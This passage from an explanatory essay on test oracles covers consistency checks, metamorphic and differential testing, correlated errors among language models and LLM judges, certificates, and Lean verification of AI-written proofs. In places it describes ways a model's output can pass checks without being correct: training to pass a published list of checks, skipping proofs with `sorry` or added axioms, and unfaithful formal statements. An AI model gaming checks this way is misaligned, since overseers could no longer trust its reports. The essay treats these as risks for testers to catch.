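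### Forecasters patched to pass the checks

If inconsistent forecasters tend to be inaccurate, removing the contradictions might make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program built around GPT-4o-mini. It asks the model a question, generates a related question such as the negation, asks that too, and then replaces the first forecast with the trader's consistent price. In the earlier example, it would change the forecast from 0.5 to 0.449. They also applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times.

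The patched forecasters became more consistent on the checks they were patched for, especially negation. They did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they changed only the instructions, telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of negation pairs whose answers added up to more than 0.2 above or below 1 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share of paraphrased questions whose answers differed by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

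Consistency is therefore a poor training target, even where it is useful to measure. Training a model to pass a published list of checks weakens whatever link those checks had with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary generate new checks that the model seems likely to fail. A tester can also withhold some kinds of check from the developer, and should ask the model related questions in separate sessions so that it can't adjust the second answer to fit the first.

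### Relations in ordinary language

The relations for sines and chessboards are exact, but with ordinary language, a tester often can't be sure that two questions are equivalent or that two answers agree.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMorph. They then ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks included answering questions about a text and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one test, GPT-4 correctly judged that a sentence didn't settle whether a second one was true, but after a paraphrase it judged that the second sentence followed from the first.

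On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation, ranging from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The researchers inspected a sample of the violations by hand (the paper gives its size as 937 in one place and 967 in another) and judged about 62% to be real faults. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the percentage of real faults among all reported violations may differ.

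The false alarms had two main causes. Sometimes the change to the input altered its meaning, as when a simulated typing error turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Sometimes both answers were acceptable, but the program comparing them treated them as contradictory. For example, a model might correctly call Charles II the son of Charles I in one answer and his successor in another.

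Rerunning the tests doesn't remove these false alarms. Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 failed tests nine more times. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. Among false alarms caused by a badly altered input, the figure was 46%, since every rerun uses the same bad input.

Giving less weight to tests that change the input too much is more promising. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing of Large Language Models*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) multiply each relation's failure rate by the altered text's similarity to the original. In their example, a relation that changes 68% of the answers at a similarity of only 0.11 scores 0.07. One that changes 33% of the answers at a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, so the tester would try it first.

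Relations that raise false alarms can still be useful for comparing versions of a system. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) recommends starting with five to ten relations and rerunning them whenever the model or its instructions change. Suppose the violation rate rises from 18% to 25% after an update. If the rate of false alarms has stayed roughly constant, the system has become less consistent. Testers can learn this without judging each violation, and can then focus on the inputs that produced new violations.

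All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates are not estimates for current systems. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool, still calls metamorphic testing of language models "unexpectedly underexplored". Researchers have begun to test agents in related ways. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites ReliabilityBench, a benchmark that evaluates agents under stress resembling real use. Terragni proposes relations for multi-agent systems. One is that, under suitable constraints, changing the order in which the system calls its agents should not change the final answer.

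This method should work better for coding agents than for chatbots. Suppose a tester renames a function throughout a project and asks an agent to fix the same bug in the original and renamed versions. The two fixes may look quite different, but the tester can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. With a chatbot, the tester would have to judge whether two paragraphs mean the same thing.

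### Consistent and wrong

A system can pass every consistency check and still give wrong answers. For example, a sine program that multiplies each correct result by 1.01 would pass the check that the sine of x equals the sine of 180° − x, because both results are too large by the same factor. It would also pass the check that adding 180° to an angle reverses the sign of the result. But it would return 1.01 for 90°, where the correct answer is 1, so testing a single known value reveals a fault that these consistency checks cannot reveal. Chen, Kuo and colleagues therefore recommend testing with both well-known values and random ones.

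Cho and colleagues could measure how often language models are consistently wrong because their test questions came with known answers. The model answered the original question incorrectly in about 37 of every 100 tests. Its answers violated the metamorphic relation in only 10 of those 37 and satisfied it in the other 27. Some of the 37 may have been acceptable answers that differed from the one on file, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A model that has learned a false fact will often repeat it however the tester phrases the question.

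The prime counter can go wrong in the same way. If it counts one non-prime near 600 billion as a prime, its counts for a trillion and for a trillion and one hundred are both too high by 1, so the difference between them is still 4. The check would find this fault only if the tester happened to choose a hundred numbers that included that non-prime, and there are ten billion such groups below a trillion.

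## Comparing with other systems and with later outcomes

Comparing the prime counter with a second, separately written program would expose its mistake near 600 billion, unless the second program's author had made the same mistake. If one program prints 37,607,912,019 for a trillion and the other prints 37,607,912,018, at least one is wrong. The tester can then compare their counts for 500 billion, 750 billion and so on until the range containing the error is small enough to check directly.

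In differential testing, engineers run two systems on the same inputs and compare the outputs. One of the two is often a reference implementation, a trusted older or simpler system. Engineers investigate every difference, because the new system, the reference or both may be wrong, or the specification may allow both answers.

### Bun's move to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The change added about a million lines in eleven days, far more than one person could read carefully in that time. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he tested the result. He is not neutral, because Anthropic owns Bun and makes the model that did the translation.

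Bun already had a large set of tests written in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. On one Linux system, the set had 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 individual checks. Sumner merged the new version only after the whole set passed on all six platforms. He did not skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed by hand that they were running. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. In a trial on three files, these reviewers compared the new file with the old one. In a later example, the reviewer saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong.

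After the merge, the team put Bun through 11 rounds of automated security review. They also began continuously feeding generated inputs to its parsers, which read code and data files. By July the parsers had run 100 billion times, and this testing had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

The old version served mostly as an indirect reference, through tests that recorded what people expected it to do in particular cases. Sumner does not describe running both versions on the same new inputs. He reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which the new version failed at something the old one did correctly. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a Zig program always executes the code inside an `assert` check, but in Rust, the build that users receive omits a `debug_assert!` check and its contents. One of these checks contained a step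 needed for reloading edited files, so reloading worked in the developers' debug build but sometimes broke for users. Testers therefore have to compare the builds that people will use.

In another regression, the agents left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code had used 2,048. This reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit. Running both versions on a few very large projects would probably have caught the error.

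Some differences were improvements. One test required Bun to report an error when it read a file nested 25,000 levels deep. The new version failed the test because it needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully. The agents also copied an indexing mistake from the Zig code. Comparing the two versions can't reveal a mistake that both contain, unless something else makes it behave differently in each.

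Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the new version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change, which is good evidence about the features Claude Code uses but little evidence about the rest of Bun.

### A C compiler tested against GCC

In early 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, and the compiler came to 100,000 lines. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that most of his effort went into the tests and the environment around the agents. He gave them existing compiler test suites, and the compiler eventually passed 99%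 of the tests in most of them. He also had the agents compile well-known open-source programs.

This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel that doesn't start gives little indication of which source file the compiler got wrong, and all 16 agents kept fixing the same bug and overwriting each other's changes. Carlini then used GCC, a long-established compiler, as the reference. His test program compiled a random majority of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If the kernel broke, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. When one file out of 1,024 is at fault, halving the number of files that could be at fault with each build finds it in ten builds. Some files worked separately but failed together, so the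 agents also had to search for bad pairs.

Carlini combined trusted kernel parts compiled by GCC with parts from the compiler being tested, then checked whether the kernel worked. Comparing the two compilers' instructions directly would have been useless, because different instructions can do the same job. Checking whether the kernel works is a coarse test, since a kernel can start normally and still contain wrong instructions in code it rarely runs. Carlini reports that the compiler still relies on GCC for part of the start-up code on x86 processors, and that new features often broke old ones.

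Outsiders then tested it on randomly generated programs. Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, reports that it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from the generator Csmith and 5 of 101 from another generator, YARPGen. A compiler miscompiles a program when it produces instructions that do the wrong thing and gives no warning. Csmith doesn't provide the correct output for its programs, so testers compile each one with two compilers and compare the results. YARPGen calculates the expected result as it generates the program.

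Regehr, whose group built both generators, shrank each failing program to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, roughly 200,000 programs from each generator produced no further miscompilation. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) reports 34 bugs and argues that the agents would have avoided them if their tests had included the generators from the start. That seems likely for these bugs, because a generator can keep producing cases that a fixed test suite lacks.

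But a generator can stop finding bugs even when many remain. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, another major compiler, when other methods found many more. The way Csmith generated programs kept it from producing the kinds that would have revealed those bugs.

### Invalid inputs and small references

The C standard leaves the meaning of some programs undefined, so two correct compilers may treat them differently. Regehr once gave Codex such a program by mistake and had to discard its "fix".

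Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, measured how much invalid inputs can mislead a tester who has a single reference. They had two language models write test inputs for programming-contest problems and took one accepted solution's output as the right answer. On one set of problems, the share of faulty programs that the tests caught seemed to rise by 11.6 percentage points for one model and 12.6 for the other when the inputs were automatically altered to create more tests. They then ran the chosen inputs through other accepted solutions and dropped every test on which any of these failed or gave a different output, which reduced the gains to 2.1 and 2.2 points.

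Two reviewers examined a sample of the inputs behind the dropped tests. Liang and colleagues estimate from the reviewers' joint verdicts that 94% of such inputs broke the problem's rules and about 4% were valid. Faulty programs had failed mainly on inputs they were never supposed to handle. The tester should therefore check that an input follows the rules before comparing outputs. A second reference helps show when the first is unreliable.

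Sometimes a reference exists only for a small version of the task. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests language models that explain why another AI system chose an action. It uses seven small simulated worlds, such as a slippery grid of 16 squares, in which a model checker can calculate the exact probability of reaching the goal from every position. Gross and Spieker used these probabilities to grade claims such as "moving right is best here". One reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-sized model passed 70%, and a very small one did worse than random guessing. Gross and Spieker think the results indicate how far to trust the same models in settings without a reference. Failure in a small world is a good reason to distrust a model, but success is weaker evidence for trusting it, because larger worlds may be harder in ways the small ones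 don't test.

### Independently written programs

A tester who has no trusted reference can compare several untrusted systems with each other. In N-version programming, separate teams write N versions of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that it was used mostly in safety-critical work, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the idea again.

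The method's value depends on whether the versions fail on different inputs. Suppose two systems each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of the inputs, or 0.01%. If each fails with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the joint failure rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.3, the probability that both systems fail is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099 = 0.00307, or about 0.31%, which is about 31 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. Out of a million inputs, the first system fails on 10,000. The second gets 9,900 of those right if the failures are independent, but only about 6,930 if the correlation is 0.3.

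*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of this assumption. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th version that had already been through several million tests.

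The individual programs were very reliable. Twenty-three of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have coincided on only about 127 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true when the angle they form is either 0° or 180°. More than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They don't blame the specification, which had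 been corrected during earlier use. They warn that their result concerns one small program and doesn't show that N-version programming is useless.

When two systems fail on the same input, comparing their answers misses the failure only if the wrong answers agree. Knight and Leveson counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference, so two versions could fail on the same input with different results. Comparing all the results would have exposed those cases. But if the systems answer only "launch" or "don't launch", two wrong answers always agree.

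Comparing programs can be useful even without a vote to choose between their outputs. Knight and Leveson note that two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither system has to identify which program is right, but this approach works only where there is a safe way to stop.

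### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text by similar methods, so they may be less independent than they appear. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

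Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared errors more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A tester who replaces a weak second model with a strong one therefore gets fewer errors from it, but a larger share of them may match the first model's errors.

The 60% figure can be combined with the earlier arithmetic, as a rough illustration:

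| Out of a million inputs | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The first system fails | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both systems fail | 100 | 3,070 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 60 | 1,842 |

With a correlation of 0.3, about 18% of the first system's failures would go unnoticed.

Some pairs of models give the same wrong answer much more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the comparisons in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. A tester comparing the two models' answers would see no difference in these cases. On a set of very hard science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs. A tester should measure this share on questions with known answers before choosing which models to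 compare.

Majority voting can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 can have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. A tester who asks a lawyer to review every question on which the models disagree would therefore miss few wrong answers, though the lawyer might have many questions to review.

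### When one model judges another

Testers often have a language model judge another model's work because this is much cheaper than paying a person. If both models make the same mistake, the judge accepts it. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

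Suppose a judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, and it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model answers 60 correctly. If the weaker model also misses all 20 questions the judge misses, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of them, the judge gives it 72 points. A stronger model that answers 90 correctly loses points wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. If its ten errors all fall among the 20 questions the judge misses, and six of them match the judge's answers, it gets 86 points. The judge has reduced a true gap of 30 points to 14. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge against known answers.

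Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. With k judges and an average error correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never be wrong.

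Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But he found a similar figure, 2.0 effective votes, when the judges had to choose the better of two responses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not simply account for the shared errors, so testers can't count on varying these factors to remove the errors.

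The Bun reviewers were separate sessions of Claude, as was the agent that wrote the code. At least two of them reviewed each line, but they missed the disappearing `debug_assert!` step. We can't tell from one case whether they shared a blind spot or the fault was just hard to see. They did catch many other bugs, and a second session of the same model is still a useful reviewer, but its approval is not independent evidence that the code is correct. A second model can also argue against the first before a human judge.

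### Waiting for the outcome

Testers can check some answers only after the outcome is known. For example, they can score Monday's forecast of Friday's weather on Saturday. They have to make sure that the system could not have known the outcome when it made the prediction and that nobody changed the prediction afterwards.

CASP, a series of experiments, has tested methods for predicting the shapes of proteins roughly every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or will soon measure. Research groups submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements.

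The assessors calculate one of the main scores, out of 100, by averaging the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their measured positions. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4, and researchers regard about 90 as comparable to laboratory measurement. The assessors did not need to understand how the network had found the shapes.

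Weather forecasting produces far more outcomes. In a 2023 comparison, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather, beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. The comparison used past weather, which makes it weaker than a blind test because developers can see the results and adjust their system. Daily use removes this weakness, and the European forecasting centre ECMWF has run a machine-learned model operationally since February 2025. Scoring the forecasts has its own oracle problem because weather stations cover only some places. Forecasters therefore also compare predictions with a reconstruction in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between observations, and that model's errors affect the score.

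Testing language models on past events is particularly risky because the outcomes may be in their training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) scored forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, of which 414 remained after a check for leaked answers. Across all 568, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and the leaks did not explain this correlation. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If the errors are similar in size and average zero, combining three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by about 8%, compared with about 32% at a correlation of 0.2.

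Outcome scores measure average performance well, but an average can hide rare faults. Suppose one temperature forecaster is wrong by 1 degree on most days and by 20 degrees on one day in a thousand, while another is always wrong by 1.05 degrees. The first has the lower average error, 1.02 degrees, but the second has the lower average squared error, 1.10 compared with 1.40. There is also a 69% chance that a whole year contains no 20-degree error, in which case the first forecaster scores better on both measures. Even a long record can contain too few once-in-a-century storms to show how well a system predicts them.

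Predictions about proteins and weather are also unusually easy to check, because the outcome arrives fairly soon and doesn't depend on the prediction. A model that predicts which patients will be alive in ten years may be obsolete before anyone can score it. When a court follows a model's recommendation to refuse bail, nobody finds out whether the suspect would have returned for trial, so the court's records can be used to identify only wrongful releases.

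## Answers that come with checkable evidence

People can check some answers without a second system or a later outcome, because the system can supply evidence along with the answer. In February 2020, a research team split a 250-digit number into its two prime factors, using about 2,700 years of processor time. Anyone with a laptop can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second and confirm that they give the original number, without knowing how the team found them.

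A certificate is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm an answer without repeating the work. Most answers need one, although a number's factors do not, because the checker can simply multiply them.

### A certificate for the shortest route

Suppose a navigation program outputs a 9 km route through B and C as the shortest from A to D. A tester can easily check the length by adding up the segments. To avoid a new search when confirming that no other route is shorter, the tester also has the program label each junction with its distance from A.

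| Road | Length | Labels at its ends | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4 km | 0 and 4 | 4 |
| B–C | 2 km | 4 and 6 | 2 |
| C–D | 3 km | 6 and 9 | 3 |
| A–C | 7 km | 0 and 6 | 6 |
| B–D | 9 km | 4 and 9 | 5 |

The checker confirms that the labels at the two ends of each road differ by no more than the road's length in kilometres. The label is 0 at A and 9 at D, and each kilometre of road can raise it by at most 1, so every route from A to D is at least 9 km long. The checker looks at each road once and never searches for a route.

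*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes programs for many tasks that give checkable evidence with each answer. Each program takes an input x and produces an answer y with a witness w, and a checker accepts y only if w proves that y is correct for x. A faulty program can still give wrong answers, but a correct checker will reject them. It will also reject a right answer that comes with a bad witness, which is a false alarm. The tester has to trust the checker and the mathematical argument behind it, but not the program, which could be a neural network that nobody understands.

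### Asking an AI system for evidence

Engineers can build the same arrangement around a language model. They decide which claims the model must support with evidence, require that evidence in a fixed format, and treat an answer without it as a failure.

| Claim | Certificate | What the checker does | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| This code has a security hole | An input that exploits it | Runs the code on that input in isolation | How serious the hole is |
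| These two programs behave differently | An input on which their outputs differ | Runs both | Which program is wrong |
| The contract lets the tenant leave early | The exact clause and its location | Finds the clause in the contract | Whether another clause overrides it |

A single input can prove that code has a security hole, but not that it has none. Showing that something doesn't exist usually requires a longer proof, and often nobody knows a short one.

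The prime counter is a difficult case too. Checking a list of all 37,607,912,018 primes would take about as long as counting them again. The counter's builders could instead have it print a separate count for each block of a million numbers. A checker would add up the million block counts, compare the sum with the total, and recount 1,000 randomly chosen blocks. If 1% of the blocks were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 23,000. If only one block were wrong, the checker would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

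### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

For some tasks, a random check is far more powerful than this. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the best-known example in *Probabilistic Machines Can Use Less Running Time* (1977). It concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to this operation. The standard method takes a trillion multiplications of single numbers to multiply two tables that each have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns.

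Suppose a program outputs C as the product of matrices A and B. The tester chooses a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two results are always equal.

For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program prints 51 instead of 50.

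| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

Each trial misses a wrong product with probability at most one half. Let D be the true product minus C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of D × r is d × rⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. Switching rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by d, so it can't be zero both times. So for every pair of choices of r that differ only in rⱼ, at least one reveals the error.

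The probability that twenty independent trials all miss the error is at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For the large tables, the twenty trials take about 6 billion multiplications, 0.6% of the number needed to calculate the product.

Unlike the block counts, this check is as good at detecting one wrong entry as a million. The guarantee holds whatever kind of error the program made, because the only randomness is in the tester's choice of r. The program must not know r before it answers, or it could print a wrong product that passes. The arithmetic must also be exact, because rounding forces the tester to tolerate small differences, and errors smaller than the tolerance can pass.

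### Blum and Kannan's program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker judges a program's answer to one input and may run the program on other inputs as well. It has to meet two conditions, except with a small probability that the tester can choose:

- If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts the answer.
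- If the program's answer to this input is wrong, the checker reports a fault.

When the answer is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may give either verdict. Blum and Kannan also require the checker's own work to take less time than solving the task, so that it can't simply solve the task itself.

One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks have the same layout, meaning that renaming the junctions of one would produce the other. Suppose the program answers "no". The checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its junction names, and asks the program whether the result has the same layout as the first network. If the two layouts differ, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the checker picked the first network. If they are the same, the program cannot tell which network was shuffled, so its answer matches the checker's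 pick only half the time. A false "no" therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

Blum and Kannan's method resembles a consistency check, but they prove that it will almost certainly catch a wrong answer. Such proofs exist only for precisely defined tasks.

### Formal proof, step by step

A mathematical proof can also serve as a certificate, provided a program can check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, this checking requires software such as Lean, the language SpecGuard uses for its specifications.

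1. A person states a claim in ordinary words, such as "the square root of 2 is not a fraction".
2. A person or a model translates it into a formal statement: no rational number q satisfies q × q = 2.
3. A model searches for a proof and writes it in Lean. Lean marks any step that doesn't follow, and the model tries again. Nobody has to read the failed attempts or the successful one.
4. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks each inference in the finished proof against the rules of logic.

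A person still has to read the formal statement, because the kernel checks whatever statement it receives. They also have to read any new definitions, since a model could define "rational" to mean something unusual. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says he uses Lean mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of verified mathematics. A statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions leaves much less to read.

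The last thing to read is the list of assumptions. Lean's keyword `sorry` lets a writer skip a proof, and a model can also add an axiom that assumes what it was supposed to prove. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list is a warning sign.

Formal proofs save a great deal of reading. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes OpenAI's August 2026 release as ten results in 249 pages, each with a formal proof. Someone who only wants to know whether the results are true can read the formal statements and the definitions behind them, and let Lean's kernel check the arguments.

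### Proofs that nobody understands

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a particular function equals zero. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a written proof, which he said would be far too long for any human to check. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean reported that it had checked the code by machine and had "full confidence" in the proof.

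People can trust such a proof without understanding it because the kernel checks every inference, whoever or whatever wrote it. They still have to confirm that the theorem it proves is the Riemann Hypothesis, but this is a much smaller job because Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is only a few lines long.

The form of the evidence matters more than its length. On 26 October, OpenAI said that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Outsiders cannot check this claim. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

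The kernel itself can be wrong. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a post-mortem in August 2026 on a soundness bug, a fault that can make the kernel accept a false statement. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a proof that passes all of them is safer to trust. But Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can share mistakes, so a small risk remains.

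Benjamin Friedman raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself. That is a good reason not to treat a Lean proof as a substitute for understanding. It is a weaker objection to using Lean as a test oracle, because an oracle only has to give the right verdict, and anyone who doubts the verdict can check the proof with another kernel.

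### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest trial of this method so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems.

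Around 45% of the papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports the repository's own figure, that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. The two figures are compatible, because some papers may include Lean code that doesn't cover their main result.

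OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some of the results without formal proofs might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error, found within a day, invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others had taken from it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to address problems including faulty proofs and hypotheses.

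None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal proofs prevent such errors, because all three withdrawals stem from one mistake in one paper, and 55% of all the papers had no Lean code.

Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean verification. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

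Asking another model for its opinion doesn't establish whether a result is correct. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes putting at least one of the high-profile results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which called it "a serious hallucination". That verdict may be correct or a false alarm, and nobody can tell which without checking the proof.

The papers with Lean code also need independent checks. Xena explains that a reader should run some tests before relying on code written by an AI. It reported on 12 November that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release.

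### When the formal statement means something else

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets a customer's balance fall below zero, and a model represents the balance as a natural number, which can't be negative. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers. The theorem "the balance is never below zero" therefore has a one-line proof, which holds even if the software lets customers withdraw money they don't have.

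Errors like this are common even in collections that researchers rely on. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) re-examined miniF2F, a standard benchmark of 488 school and competition problems with formal statements, and found discrepancies between the formal statement and the original wording in more than half of the problems. That count includes simplifications as well as errors.

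They also had models do the whole job, from reading a problem to proving it. The best combination succeeded about 36% of the time, counting only proofs of the problem as originally worded. Published success rates were 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which would suggest about 67% for the two together.

Newer models still make such errors. In the SpecGuard study, about 13% of the hand-checked conflicts came from unfaithful translations. Nobody has published a comparable rate for OpenAI's manuscripts.

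The best-documented recent case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof that solutions to these equations can break down. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the paper and the Lean proof don't match. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves less. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

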